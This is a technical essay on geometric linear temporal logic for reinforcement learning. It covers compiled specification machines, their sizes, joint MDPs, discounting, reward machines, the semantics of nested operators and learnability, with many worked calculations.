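The 0.0199 in the fourth row is the chance that at least one of two coins ends its operator, either the "until" or the outer "eventually". Green has no effect in the *before red* state unless red also holds, which enforces the order. Blue has no effect after red. The 2017 paper illustrates this with a 25-cell grid that has a partial wall of blue cells between red and green. The best policy takes the agent around the wall to red and then straight through it to green.

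*Weakly-Supervised Classifier Learning via Temporal Logic* (Gleyzer, 2019) provides a check on step 4. This Brown University undergraduate thesis, supervised by Littman, gives a machine for "eventually a and then eventually b" at an expiry probability of 0.01, generated by a program that Cambridge Yang wrote. The machine waits for a with probability 0.99 per step, moves on after a with probability 0.98, and accepts on b with probability 1. These probabilities match those above, but the machine has five states where step 4 gives four. Gleyzer describes two of the five as low-probability states for expired operators, so the program evidently handled some expiries differently from the 2017 tables.

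A compiled machine also makes it easy to compute the satisfaction probability of any particular run. Each label has a matrix of transition probabilities, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state. If we multiply these matrices in the order in which the labels occur, the entry in the row for the initial state and the column for accept is the probability that the formula has been satisfied. Gleyzer used this product to train a neural network on sequences of handwritten digits, each paired with a formula that the sequence satisfied, such as "eventually 2 and then eventually 0". The network learned to recognise single digits with 97% accuracy without labels for the individual images.

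Suppose the agent in the red-green task crosses plain cells for five readings, is on red at reading 6, crosses four more plain cells and is on green at reading 11. Each reading before the last multiplies the chance of success by 0.9801, so the formula is true with probability 0.9801¹⁰, or about 0.82. About 4% of such runs enter the *red needed again* state, and all of those fail because this agent never goes back to red (own calculations).

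A single "eventually green" would be true in the same run with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. The probability is lower here because two operators are always running: the "until" and the outer "eventually" before red, and the two "eventually" operators after it. Each operator lasts 100 readings on average, but the first of the two expires after about 50. A designer who wants about 100 readings for the whole task would need to set μ to about 0.005 (own calculations). This isn't obvious from the formula, and a designer could easily choose μ by considering only one operator at a time.

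### How large the machine gets

The size of a specification MDP follows from the rules. Let n be the number of running states.

| Formula | Running states |
|---|---|
| atomic proposition | 1 |
| ¬φ, ◇_μ φ, □_μ φ | n, as for φ |
| φ₁ U_μ φ₂ | n₁ × n₂ |
| φ₁ ∧ φ₂, φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) − 1 |

"Eventually" and "always" therefore add no states. The growth comes mostly from "and" and "or", which need extra states to record whether one side has already finished. In a formula with m occurrences of atomic propositions, the number of running states is at most 2ᵐ − 1 (own calculation). Colours occur four times in the red-green formula, so the bound is 15. The rules above produce seven running states, of which only three are reachable.

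The task determines how much of this growth is unavoidable. "Visit ten places in any order" is a conjunction of ten "eventually" formulas and has 1,023 running states. If the places are distinct, all of these states are reachable, because the agent needs to know which places it has visited. "Visit ten places in this order" also has 1,023 running states, but only ten are reachable (own calculations). A sensible compiler therefore starts from the initial state and generates other states only when some label leads to them.

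The number of possible labels is a separate problem because it doubles with each added proposition, so three colours give eight labels. Gleyzer names this as a main drawback of the compiled machines for tasks with many classes. The problem is often less serious in a given environment, because only the labels that occur there matter. If every cell in a grid has at most one of the three colours, the grid produces at most four labels.

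To plan or learn, the agent needs a joint MDP that combines the environment with the machine, and its size depends on the product of their sizes. The run ends at an accept or reject state, with a reward for accept. The 2017 paper reports that its 25-cell grids become 98-state MDPs but gives no breakdown. Three running states in each of 25 cells make at most 75 combinations, so the figure presumably includes copies of accept or reject for different cells.

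Ordinary LTL has the same problem, often in a worse form. *Good-for-MDP State Reduction for Stochastic LTL Planning* (Weinhuber, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2025) describes the size of LTL automata as a major factor in how far planning scales, and proposes a way to shrink them. Gopalan and colleagues note that finding a policy for an LTL formula takes time doubly exponential in the formula's length in the worst case, though it is usually faster in practice. GLTL machines stay within a single exponential partly because each operator follows only one attempt at its operand at a time. The restarts that make this possible also change what some nested formulas mean.

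Geometric horizons are memoryless, so the five-state machine does not track elapsed time. It does need a separate state for having reached red, because reaching red changes what the agent must do next and which labels are dangerous. Changing μ from 0.01 to 0.001 alters the numbers in the table but adds no states.

Fixed deadlines would require many more states. If all three operators lasted exactly 100 readings, the machine would have to count the readings, and the red-green task would have about 200 running states instead of three. If the inner "eventually" instead lasted only 20 readings, so that green had to follow soon after red, the machine would need two counters and about 1,900 running states (own calculations).

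The compromise of ten geometric stages per operator also needs more copies when several operators run together, because two operators running at the same time can be in any of 10 × 10 combinations of stages. *Before red* and *red seen* then need 100 copies each and *red needed again* needs ten, for a total of 210 (own calculation), about as many as three equal deadlines of 100 readings would need.

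## From specification to rewards and termination

A specification MDP scores a sequence of labels, but the agent also has to know how its actions produce those labels. Littman and colleagues therefore run the environment and the specification MDP in parallel as a single decision problem, the joint MDP.

### Building the joint MDP

The construction starts with a cross product. A state of the joint MDP is a pair (s, q), where s is a state of the environment and q is a state of the machine. When the agent acts, the environment moves to a new state, the labelling function gives that state's label, and the machine moves on the label. If P stands for the environment's transition probabilities, τ for the machine's and L for the labelling function, the probability of a joint move from (s, q) to (s′, q′) under action a is

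P(s′ | s, a) × τ(q′ | q, L(s′)).

Reading 1 comes from the initial state, so the machine must read one label before the agent's first action. An implementation that skips this step would not detect an agent that starts on a forbidden cell.

Next, every pair in which the machine has accepted or rejected becomes a sink, a state that the run never leaves. The agent receives a reward of +1 for reaching an accepting sink and no other rewards. The 2017 paper attaches the +1 to the accepting states themselves, so an implementer has to make sure that the agent receives it only on arrival, not on every later step it spends there.

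Any standard planner, such as value iteration, can then solve the joint MDP if the transition probabilities are known, and any standard learner, such as Q-learning, can solve it if they are not. The resulting policy picks an action based on the pair (s, q), so the machine's state serves as the agent's memory.

A run's total reward is 1 if the machine accepts and 0 if it doesn't. A policy's expected total reward is therefore the probability that the machine accepts, which is the probability of satisfying the specification over the randomness of both the environment and the coins.

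This argument needs an undiscounted sum. The coins end every run eventually, which avoids the difficulty that undiscounted sums often have with runs that go on forever. In the red-green task with μ = 0.01, each reading ends the run with probability at least 0.01. *Approximating Fixpoints of Approximated Functions* (2025) argues that undiscounted rewards are the more general setting, since a discount factor γ is equivalent to a sink that every state reaches with probability 1 − γ at each step. The red-green task uses this generality, because an uneventful reading ends the run with probability 0.0199 before red but only 0.01 afterwards.

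Most learning software takes a discount factor, which is easy to leave on. With μ = 0.01 and an extra discount factor of 0.99, a reward for "eventually" is multiplied by 0.9801 at each step, as if the operator's mean horizon were about 50 steps instead of 100 (own calculation).

### Discounting instead of coin flips

For a formula with one temporal operator, the designer can replace the coins with a discount factor. For ◇_μ p, the satisfaction probability (1 − μ)ᵀ⁻¹ equals the discounted value of a reward of 1 at the first p, followed by termination.

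"Always" takes one more step because its expiry counts as success. Let W(s) be the best achievable chance of satisfying □_μ ¬b just before the machine reads the label of s. If b holds in s, W(s) = 0. Otherwise the operator expires with probability μ or the agent moves on:

W(s) = μ + (1 − μ) max_a Σ P(s′ | s, a) W(s′).

Now subtract 1 from every value and write U(s) = W(s) − 1. Then U(s) = −1 if b holds, and otherwise the μ cancels:

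U(s) = (1 − μ) max_a Σ P(s′ | s, a) U(s′).

This is the standard equation for a discounted problem with discount factor 1 − μ, so "always not b" ranks policies exactly as they would be ranked if the first b incurred a penalty of 1 and ended the episode.

| Formula | Reward | The run ends | Expected discounted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| ◇_μ p | +1 at the first p | at the first p | satisfaction probability |
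| □_μ ¬b | −1 at the first b | at the first b | satisfaction probability minus 1 |
| q U_μ p | +1 at the first p | at the first p, or at the first reading with neither q nor p | satisfaction probability |

The "until" row has a precedent in control theory. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) studies how to reach a target set before the process dies. It observes that discounting this objective adds the requirement that the process reach the target before an independent, geometrically distributed time.

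The standard rewards for the cart-pole and mountain car benchmarks express GLTL objectives on a different scale. Cart-pole gives a reward of +1 per step until the pole falls. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the fall at reading T, the return is (1 − 0.99ᵀ⁻¹)/0.01, which is exactly 100 times the probability of satisfying □_μ ¬q at μ = 0.01. Mountain car gives a reward of −1 per step until the car reaches the flag. With the same discount factor, its return is 100 times the satisfaction probability of ◇_μ p, minus 100. The formulas and the usual rewards therefore rank all policies identically, apart from the effect of the software's step limits and provided that q also covers a cart that strays too far (own calculations). For these two tasks, switching from rewards to GLTL makes the description more readable but leaves the problem unchanged.

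The results in these examples depend in large part on termination. In the 2017 paper's small example, no size of penalty on the bad states produces the desired behaviour, but this assumes that the run continues after the agent touches one. If touching a bad state ends the run, a reward of +1 at the goal is enough. Littman and colleagues attribute GLTL's success in this example to a bit of memory that records whether the agent has met a bad state, but ending the run has the same effect.

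The discounted form is also much better for learning. Suppose that an untrained mountain car needs 1,000 steps to reach the flag by chance. With sampled coins at μ = 0.01, only about one episode in 23,000 would last that long, so the agent would almost never get a reward. With discounting, each episode can run until the car reaches the flag. Even a trained car that always arrives after 100 steps would get a reward in only 37% of its sampled episodes, but its discounted return would be 0.37 every time (own calculations).

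When a formula has several operators, discounting can replace only the expiries that end the run. In the red-green task with μ = 0.01, an uneventful reading before red gets a discount factor of 0.9801. After red, a reading without green gets a discount factor of 0.99, but there is a 1% chance that the inner "eventually" has expired and the agent has to return to red (own calculations). The machine still needs a random transition for that expiry because it changes what the agent has to do next.

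Single-operator GLTL is therefore ordinary discounted reinforcement learning with termination. The language becomes useful when a task has several parts, because the compiler determines what the agent has to remember and how the parts combine.

### Comparison with reward machines

Reward machines provide the same kind of memory and are now much better known. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) define one as a finite-state machine that takes as input the propositions that currently hold, moves to a new state and outputs a reward. In their main example, an agent must bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine moves from its first state to a second when the agent picks up the coffee, and outputs a reward of 1 when the agent then reaches the office. Stepping on a decoration ends the run with no reward. As in GLTL, the agent learns in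 the cross product of the environment and the machine, and it receives no reward after termination.

A specification MDP is a reward machine with a single possible reward. It differs formally from an ordinary reward machine mainly in that its transitions are random. *Learning Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Stochastic Reward Processes* (Velasquez, Beckus and colleagues, 2021) introduced the general version, called a probabilistic reward machine. In its variant of the coffee task, the coffee machine has a 10% chance of producing weak coffee, which the office rejects. That probability is a fact about the world that one could estimate from data, whereas the transition probabilities in GLTL are part of the specification, so the designer chooses them and the learner can know them exactly. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes a different extension,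 in which the reward amounts are random, for example because the purity of mined ore varies.

A learner can exploit this knowledge. Lin and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*, assume that the agent knows the machine and has to learn only the environment. Their algorithm, UCBVI-PRM, averages the values of the machine's possible next states, weighted by their known probabilities, instead of relying on the one observed. They measure its performance by regret, the total reward that the agent loses while learning compared with an optimal policy. After enough steps, the main term of their regret bound doesn't depend on the number of machine states, whereas the worst-case regret of a standard algorithm applied to the cross product grows with the square root of that number. The square root is about 1.7 for the red-green task, which has three running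 states, and about 32 for "visit ten places in any order", which has 1,023 (own calculations). The averaging step carries over directly to GLTL, but their analysis does not, because it covers episodes of fixed length and GLTL's horizons are random.

Reward machines assign rewards more flexibly than GLTL does. They can reward partial progress, give different amounts for different achievements, and describe tasks that never end. A GLTL formula can only be true or false, and its machine gives a reward only once. But with GLTL, the designer doesn't have to choose reward amounts or draw the machine by hand. This advantage is smaller than it was in 2017 because, as Toro Icarte and colleagues point out, programs can translate specifications in several other languages into reward machines.

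Alur, Bastani and colleagues show in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) that such a translation can also handle a preference for speed without random transitions. They study a version of Almagor, Boker and Kupferman's discounted logic, in which "eventually p" is worth λⁿ if p first holds after n steps, and "always p" is worth 1 − λⁿ if p first fails after n steps. With λ = 1 − μ, these are the GLTL values. If every operator in a formula has the same λ, their compiler produces a deterministic reward machine whose total discounted reward equals the formula's value.

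Discounted LTL gives a conjunction the lower of its two statements' values, while GLTL requires both statements to come true and uses an independent random draw for each. For a fixed run in which each statement has a value of 0.5, the conjunction has a value of 0.5 in discounted LTL and 0.25 in GLTL.

### The two grid worlds

The 2017 paper demonstrates the joint MDP on two 25-cell grids, using the red-green task. The agent can move north, south, east or west, and a move has a 0.02 probability of going in one of the other three directions. Each joint MDP has 98 states.

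In the first grid, the best policy takes the agent to red and then to green. In the second, the agent goes around the blue wall before reaching red and crosses it afterwards. The paper says the red-then-green behaviour is hard to get with a standard reward function, since both colours would need a positive reward and the agent might reasonably stop at either. This is true of rewards that depend only on the cell, but a reward machine that rewards green only after red would avoid the problem. The grids therefore show the value of memory more than the value of random horizons.

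Littman and colleagues also write that the agent keeps its distance from dangerous cells whenever possible. How far this goes depends on μ, whose value they do not report. If a slip is equally likely to go in each of the three wrong directions, then before red, a step alongside a blue cell carries a risk of about 0.7%. At μ = 0.01, a detour of two extra steps lowers the chance of success by about 4%, as much as six steps alongside blue, so the agent would often stay alongside blue. At μ = 0.001, the same detour lowers the chance by only 0.4%, and the agent would take it to avoid a single risky step (own calculations).

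The paper shows the optimal path in each of these illustrative grids, but gives no baseline, learning curve or satisfaction probabilities. It solves both joint MDPs directly, so the examples don't test whether GLTL makes learning easier, which was the main reason for introducing random horizons.

### What happens when an operator expires during execution

In planning, expiry is a way of scoring behaviour and need not correspond to anything in the world. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, distinguish discount factors that describe a real chance of termination, such as an engine failure or someone shutting down a robot, from those the designer adds. GLTL's coins belong to the second group. A robot still exists after its "eventually" expires, so the designer has to decide what happens to the coins once the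 robot starts acting.

The literal approach is to keep sampling expiry at every step. The machine then eventually enters a sink, where every action has the same value and the policy gives no guidance. If a mountain car needs 100 steps to reach the flag, the machine would enter the sink before it arrives in 63% of runs at μ = 0.01. In cart-pole, expiry counts as success, so keeping the pole up afterward no longer affects the value.

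The obvious remedy is to flip coins only during planning. During execution, the agent updates the machine's state from the labels and always follows the policy for "not yet expired". This works well for a single operator because the geometric distribution is memoryless, so the same policy is optimal at step 10 and at step 10,000 as long as the operator is still running. In the red-green task, the agent switches from *before red* to *red seen* when it reaches red, and never enters the state in which it has to go back.

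The remedy can fail when the best plan depends on seeing an operator expire. Suppose that a robot has to guard a gate and also report at an office one step away:

□_μ gate ∧ ◇_μ office.

In the joint MDP, the robot can see when its "always" has expired. The best policy is to stay at the gate until then and go to the office immediately afterwards. With μ = 0.01, this succeeds with probability 0.0099/0.0199, or about 0.50. If nobody flips the coins during execution, the "always" never expires, so the robot guards the gate forever without reporting and has no chance of satisfying the formula (own calculations).

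A robot that can't see the coins has to decide in advance when to leave. If it leaves after k readings at the gate, the formula is true with probability 0.99ᵏ(1 − 0.99ᵏ), which peaks at 0.25 when k is 69 (own calculation). The optimal value therefore depends on whether the robot can react to expiry. It is 0.50 in the joint MDP of the 2017 paper and 0.25 under the definition in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, which fixes the whole label sequence before averaging over the coins. The two definitions agree for a formula with a single operator, because its expiry ends the run and leaves nothing to react to.

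One possible solution is for a GLTL agent to track the probability that each of its operators has expired, instead of remembering coin flips. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) does something similar for a logic with explicit time limits. Its machine stores the probability of being in each internal state, and the learner treats this list as part of the current state. For the robot at the gate, however, the probability of expiry depends only on how long it has been there, so the agent would in effect be counting steps. Alur and colleagues find the same need for memory in discounted LTL, using a two-state example with the same conflict between staying and leaving. The memory that the best policy needs grows as λ approaches 1, and when operators have different discount factors, no finite amount of memory is always enough.

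## What happens when operators are nested

A task such as "keep coming back to the charger" is written □_μ ◇_μ charger, with one temporal operator inside another. The 2017 paper explains nested operators only informally, so the compiler's rules are the only exact definition it gives. Alur and colleagues complain that GLTL has "unclear semantics for nesting operators", and Yang and colleagues class it as an "LTL-like objective" because its semantics differ from LTL's. The compiler's rules are precise enough, but they give some nested formulas a meaning that a reader who knows LTL would not expect.

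### One attempt at a time

In LTL, □φ is true if φ is true of the sequence of readings starting at reading 1, of the sequence starting at reading 2, and so on. If φ is itself temporal, the tests of φ on these sequences overlap. For □◇g, the test that starts at reading 1 may still be undecided when the tests from readings 2 and 3 begin, because g has not yet been true.

The compiled machine contains only one copy of the inner machine, so it follows one attempt at φ at a time. It restarts for a new attempt only after the current one has accepted or rejected, so it never tests φ starting from the readings in between.

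This often makes no difference. For example, the response pattern □_μ(b → ◇_μ g) means "whenever there is a request, a reply follows". The machine ignores a second request that arrives while it is waiting for a reply to the first, but the same reply answers both. The coin is memoryless, so the time left on the first request's horizon has the same distribution as a fresh horizon for the second.

There are at least two other ways to define nested formulas. The most literal transfer from LTL would start a new attempt at every reading and draw a separate horizon for each. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* takes a middle course in its appendix on GLTL. Its definition tests the inner formula afresh at every reading, as LTL does, but each operator in the formula has a single stream of coin flips that all its attempts share. If the coin of the inner "eventually"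 comes up at reading 40, every attempt still waiting at that point expires together. Written out for □◇g, the definition is

(¬e₂ U g) U ((¬e₂ U g) ∧ e₁),

where e₁ marks the expiry of "always" and e₂ the expiry of "eventually".

The compiled machine and the shared-coin definition differ when the outer operator expires. If an outer "always" expires before g has occurred in an inner attempt, the machine accepts at once, whereas with shared coins g must still occur before the inner coin comes up. If the outer operator is "eventually", the machine requires the inner formula to be finished before the outer operator expires, while with shared coins it only needs to have started by then. Littman is an author of both papers, and the later one presents its definition as a formalisation of the 2017 language, so neither version is clearly the official one.

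### Recurrence: "always eventually g"

The machine for □_μ₁ ◇_μ₂ g has one running state, and its behaviour follows from the rules for the two operators. At a reading with g, the inner "eventually" accepts. The outer "always" then expires with probability μ₁, which means accept, or else restarts the inner machine. At a reading without g, the inner operator first expires with probability μ₂, which makes the whole formula false. If it survives, the outer coin is flipped as before. With both probabilities at 0.01:

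| Label | Accept | Reject | Keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 |
| not g | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 0.9801 |

Every reading brings a chance of acceptance, whether or not g holds. The only effect of a reading without g is an extra 1% risk of rejection. If K is the horizon of the outer "always" and N is the number of readings without g among the first K, the probability that the formula is true is therefore

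E[(1 − μ₂)ᴺ].

N counts misses whether or not they are consecutive, so ten misses in a row contribute the same factor as ten isolated misses within the same horizon, 0.99¹⁰ or about 0.90. This follows from memorylessness. An attempt that has waited nine readings for g is no closer to expiring than one that has just restarted, so a visit to g that resets the wait only avoids the risk at that reading.

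The next table compares the three definitions, again with both expiry probabilities set to 0.01. Where g recurs, it first holds at reading 1 (own calculations).

| When g holds | LTL | Compiled machine | Shared coins | Separate horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at every reading | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| at every other reading | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| at every tenth reading | 1 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
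| at readings 1 to 100 only | 0 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| never | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row is the most worrying. An agent that never goes near g satisfies "always eventually g" half the time, because the "always" is about as likely to expire before the "eventually" as after it. An agent that returns to g every ten readings forever, as the LTL formula requires, does hardly any better. An agent that stays at g for 100 readings and then leaves for good easily beats the one that keeps returning.

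With shared coins, the agent that never visits g gets 0, as it should. The patrol's score is almost the same as the machine's, since each miss still multiplies the score by 0.99. Separate horizons lower the patrol's score much more, because each of the nine readings in a gap starts its own attempt, and all nine attempts have to succeed.

Littman and colleagues suggest combining patterns like this one to specify patrol routes. Suppose a robot has to keep visiting two stations, A and B, separated by one corridor cell. The natural formula is □_μ ◇_μ a ∧ □_μ ◇_μ b. With every μ set to 0.01, a robot that starts at A and walks back and forth forever satisfies the formula with probability 0.32, while one that stays at A forever satisfies it with probability 0.50 (own calculations). The walking robot does worse because each reading at a station counts as a miss for the other station, but each reading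 in the corridor counts as a miss for both.

In the joint MDP, where the robot sees the coins, the best policy is to stay at A until the "always" for A expires and then walk to B, which succeeds with probability 0.66. If nobody flips the coins during execution, a robot following this policy never leaves A, like the robot at the gate. The shared-coin definition gives 0.32 for walking back and forth and 0 for staying put, so walking back and forth at least ranks first (own calculations).

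Response formulas do better, because the machine's state records whether a request is open. In □_μ(b → ◇_μ g), a reading without an open request carries no risk of rejection. If a request comes every 100 readings, starting at reading 1, and the agent always replies five readings later, the formula is satisfied with probability 0.93. But an agent that ignores a request forever still satisfies the formula from that point on with probability 0.50 (own calculations).

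### Stability: "eventually always p"

The formula for keeping a pendulum upright, ◇_μ₁ □_μ₂ p ("eventually always p"), is the negation of a recurrence formula, "always eventually not p". Its machine also has one running state. At a reading with p, the inner "always" expires with probability μ₂, and the machine accepts. If it doesn't expire, the outer "eventually" may, in which case the machine rejects. At a reading without p, the inner "always" fails and restarts, but the outer operator keeps running with probability 1 − μ₁.

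The agent loses no progress towards an unbroken stretch of p after a restart, because the coin is memoryless and the machine returns to the state it was already in. The probability of success is 1 − E[(1 − μ₂)ᴹ], where M is the number of readings with p within the outer horizon, so again only the number of these readings matters.

| When p holds | LTL | Compiled machine | Shared coins | Separate horizons |
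|---|---|---|---|---|
| at every reading | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| from reading 51 onwards | 1 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| at all but every tenth reading | 0 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| at readings 1 to 100 only | 0 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| at every other reading | 0 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

(Own calculations, with both expiry probabilities at 0.01. In the third row p fails at readings 10, 20, 30 and so on. In the last it first holds at reading 1.)

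A perfectly steady pendulum gets only 0.50 from the compiled machine, because the inner "always" has to expire before the outer "eventually" does. A pendulum that falls at every tenth reading gets 0.48. A pendulum that is upright at every other reading from the start is not stable in an engineer's sense, but it scores higher than one that takes 50 steps to swing up and then stays there.

With shared coins, the steady pendulum gets 1.00, far above all the unsteady ones, because "always p" is already true from reading 1 and so satisfies the outer operator immediately. Separate horizons do badly here because every reading starts a new attempt with a new horizon, some horizons last only one or two readings, and a single success is enough. A pendulum that stays up for 100 readings and then falls for good will almost always succeed on at least one attempt.

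LTL distinguishes swinging through the top forever from staying there, but the compiled machines reduce both formulas to time spent at p. Under either formula, one more reading at p raises the value wherever it comes in the run, and regular returns or unbroken stretches add nothing further. The problem is even starker in logics for runs of fixed length, where, as Alur and colleagues point out, both formulas mean only that p holds at the last step.

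### Choosing the two expiry probabilities

The designer can give the two operators different horizons, and an obvious hope is that the right choice would repair these scores. Suppose that the pattern of labels repeats quickly compared with both horizons. For small μ₁ (outer) and μ₂ (inner), the compiled machines then give approximately

□◇g: μ₁ / (μ₁ + uμ₂)

◇□p: vμ₂ / (μ₁ + vμ₂),

where u is the share of readings without g and v the share with p (own derivation). Both depend on the expiry probabilities only through their ratio. Making both horizons a thousand times longer leaves "never g" at 0.50, so a nested formula need not approach its LTL meaning as the horizons grow. A formula with a single operator does.

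Changing the ratio moves all the scores in the same direction. A designer who wants a pendulum to be upright for about 100 steps at some point in the next 1,000 would set μ₁ = 0.001 and μ₂ = 0.01. That raises the steady pendulum's score from 0.50 to 0.91, but it also raises the score of a pendulum that is upright at every other reading from 0.34 to 0.83. No ratio makes the two scores differ by more than about 0.17. The scores are even closer for recurrence. With a long outer horizon, returning every ten readings scores 0.10 and never visiting scores 0.09. With a long inner horizon, the scores are 0.92 and 0.91. The gap never gets much above 0.03 when both probabilities are small (own calculations).

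Under the shared-coin definition, the ratio between the inner and outer horizons is a useful setting for designers to adjust. With an outer horizon of 100 readings on average and an inner one of 1,000, the agent that returns every ten readings gets 0.91 and the agent that never visits gets 0. The steady pendulum gets 1.00 and the one that is upright at every other reading gets 0.05 (own calculations). Giving the inner operator the longer horizon comes closest to LTL in this version, though some designers will find it odd.

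The chained stages described earlier are another way to repair the compiled machine. Suppose that the inner operator has ten stages that each expire with probability 0.1, instead of a single coin with μ₂ = 0.01. Its mean horizon is still 100 readings, but a restart now sends it back to the first stage, so an interruption loses any completed stages. The results below use an outer μ₁ of 0.001 (own calculations).

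| Formula | Pattern | Single inner stage | Ten inner stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| □◇g | g at every tenth reading | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| □◇g | g never | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| ◇□p | p at every reading | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| ◇□p | p at all but every tenth reading | 0.90 | 0 |
| ◇□p | p at every other reading | 0.83 | 0 |

The ones and zeros are exact, because ten stages need at least ten readings and none of these patterns leaves the inner operator running that long without a restart. With longer gaps, the stages can run out. If g is false for 50 readings in a row, this happens in about 2% of cases, whereas a single coin comes up in about 39% (own calculations).

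Getting recurrence and stability back takes ten running states instead of one, which seems a modest increase. This gives up part of GLTL's original advantage, that the machine needs no states to track the passage of time. But "come back regularly" and "stay there without a break" are statements about the passage of time, so a machine can't express them without keeping track of it.

### A nested "until"

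The problems so far come from the coins. Restarts can also change a formula's meaning when the coins hardly matter, as in a shorter way of writing the red-green task:

¬blue U_μ (red ∧ ◇_μ green),

or "avoid blue until (red and eventually green)". In LTL, this formula is equivalent to the 2017 paper's longer one, (¬blue U red) ∧ ◇(red ∧ ◇green). Both require a red reading with no blue before it and green at that reading or later. Blue is allowed after red, since "red and eventually green" is already true at the red reading.

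The compiled machine for the shorter formula instead requires the agent to avoid blue all the way to green. When the agent reaches red, the inner machine has not yet accepted, because the agent still has to reach green. The machine for ¬blue restarts at every reading. If the agent steps on blue before it reaches green, ¬blue rejects while the other operand is still running, and the rule for "until" sends that combination to reject.

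This entry, unlike the one in the neighbouring row, is not a misprint. Littman and colleagues describe the operands of "until" as tasks, and explain that the formula fails if the agent fails at φ₁ before it succeeds at φ₂. On that view, "red and eventually green" succeeds when the agent gets to green. In LTL, the formula is already true at red if green follows later. A machine that reads labels one by one can't know at that point whether green will follow.

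In the 2017 paper's second grid, the agent can cut through the blue wall after reaching red under the longer formula, but it would go around the wall under the shorter one.

The earlier run crosses plain cells for five readings, then is on red at reading 6 and on green at reading 11. With every μ at 0.01, the longer formula is true with probability 0.82, with or without a blue cell at reading 8. The shorter formula is true with probability 0.86 without the blue cell and 0 with it. Under the shared-coin definition, the probabilities are 0.86 for the longer formula and 0.90 for the shorter one, with or without the blue cell (own calculations). Even under this definition, two formulas that are equivalent in LTL have slightly different values, because the longer one contains an extra operator that can expire.

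Adding one more running state would make the compiled machine agree with LTL here. The state would record that the agent has stepped on blue since reaching red. If the agent reaches green in that state, the machine accepts. If the inner "eventually" expires first, the machine rejects, because any later red would come after blue. The published rules have no general way to add such states, so a designer has to know about the problem and write the longer formula.

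### Comparison with discounted LTL

Discounted LTL avoids most of these difficulties because it combines values differently. In *Discounting in LTL*, Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014) give each path a value between 0 and 1. "Not" subtracts the value from 1, "or" takes the larger of two values, and a discounted "eventually φ" takes the highest discounted value of φ from any later point. They describe this as discounting "without accumulation", since it uses the value at one moment instead of adding or multiplying values across all moments.

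The value of a nested formula depends on unbroken stretches. In the version that Alur and colleagues use, a stretch of p that starts after n steps and lasts m steps has the value λ₁ⁿ(1 − λ₂ᵐ), and the value of "eventually always p" is the value of the best stretch. With both discount factors at 0.99, the steady pendulum gets 1.00, the one that falls at every tenth reading gets 0.09, and the one that is upright at every other reading gets 0.01. The value of "always eventually g" depends in the same way on the worst stretch without g. Returning every ten readings gets 0.91 and never visiting gets 0 (own calculations). These values are much closer to the LTL truth values than the compiled machine's scores are, and they require no extra stages or careful choice of ratio.

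Almagor and colleagues also let the designer mix discounted operators with ordinary ones. Their example is a disk whose bits flip at random, with a repair procedure that at first causes more errors and fixes them only if it runs for long enough. The formula puts a discounted "eventually" inside an ordinary "always", so the worst episode in the infinite run determines the quality of the disk. This suits the example because stopping the procedure too soon even once causes many errors. Alur and colleagues instead require every temporal operator to be discounted.

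Discounted LTL judges a run by its worst moment, so it can score a single lapse the same as endless lapses. Suppose an agent at g leaves for nine readings, comes back and never leaves again. Discounted LTL gives it 0.91, the same as an agent that leaves for nine readings out of every ten forever, because the first gap is the worst in both runs. GLTL's compiled machine gives the single lapse 0.92 and the endless lapses 0.53 (own calculations). If each missed reading does separate harm, as when a guard leaves a door unwatched, adding up the misses is the better measure.

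## Learning from finite experience

Littman and colleagues introduced random horizons mainly so that agents could learn temporal tasks from a finite number of trials.

### A choice that no sample settles

The 2017 paper uses a small example to show why learning from finite experience can be impossible with LTL. An agent starts in a state where g holds and has two actions. Each action keeps the agent there with some fixed probability and otherwise "leaks", taking it to a state where g is false. The task is □g, "always g".

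An action that never leaks satisfies the formula with probability 1, while one that leaks once in a billion steps satisfies it with probability 0, because a leak is certain over an infinite run. If exactly one of the two actions never leaks, the agent has to find out which. Otherwise, the choice makes no difference.

No finite number of trials can rule out a small enough leak probability, and any nonzero leak probability reduces the value from 1 to 0. If an action leaks once in a thousand trials on average, the probability of seeing no leak in a thousand trials is still 0.37. The probability is about the same for a million trials with a one-in-a-million leak (own calculations).

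### The simulation lemma

Discounted rewards avoid this difficulty because of the simulation lemma, which *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) traces to *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002). An agent that estimates the transition probabilities from data may get them slightly wrong, but for any loss the designer will accept, there is a level of accuracy at which the best policy in the estimated model stays within that loss in the real environment.

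The exact version compares one policy in two MDPs that have the same states, actions and rewards, with every reward between 0 and 1. Let ε be the most probability that the model misplaces in a single step. The policy's two values then differ by at most

γε / (1 − γ)².

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the number of steps on which the error can occur, and the other from the later reward it can affect. In the real environment, the policy that is best in the model falls short of the truly best policy by at most twice this amount, because the model's value estimate may be too high for the first policy and too low for the second.

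LTL has no such lemma. Suppose that the first action never leaks and the second leaks once in a billion steps, but the agent's model swaps them. The model's error is only one part in a billion, but the policy that is best under the model satisfies □g with probability 0, while always taking the first action would satisfy it with probability 1.

### The example with a random horizon

Now change the task to □_μ g and let ε be the leak probability of the chosen action. The coin flip comes before the move, so the earlier cart-pole calculation applies and the value is

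μ / (μ + (1 − μ)ε).

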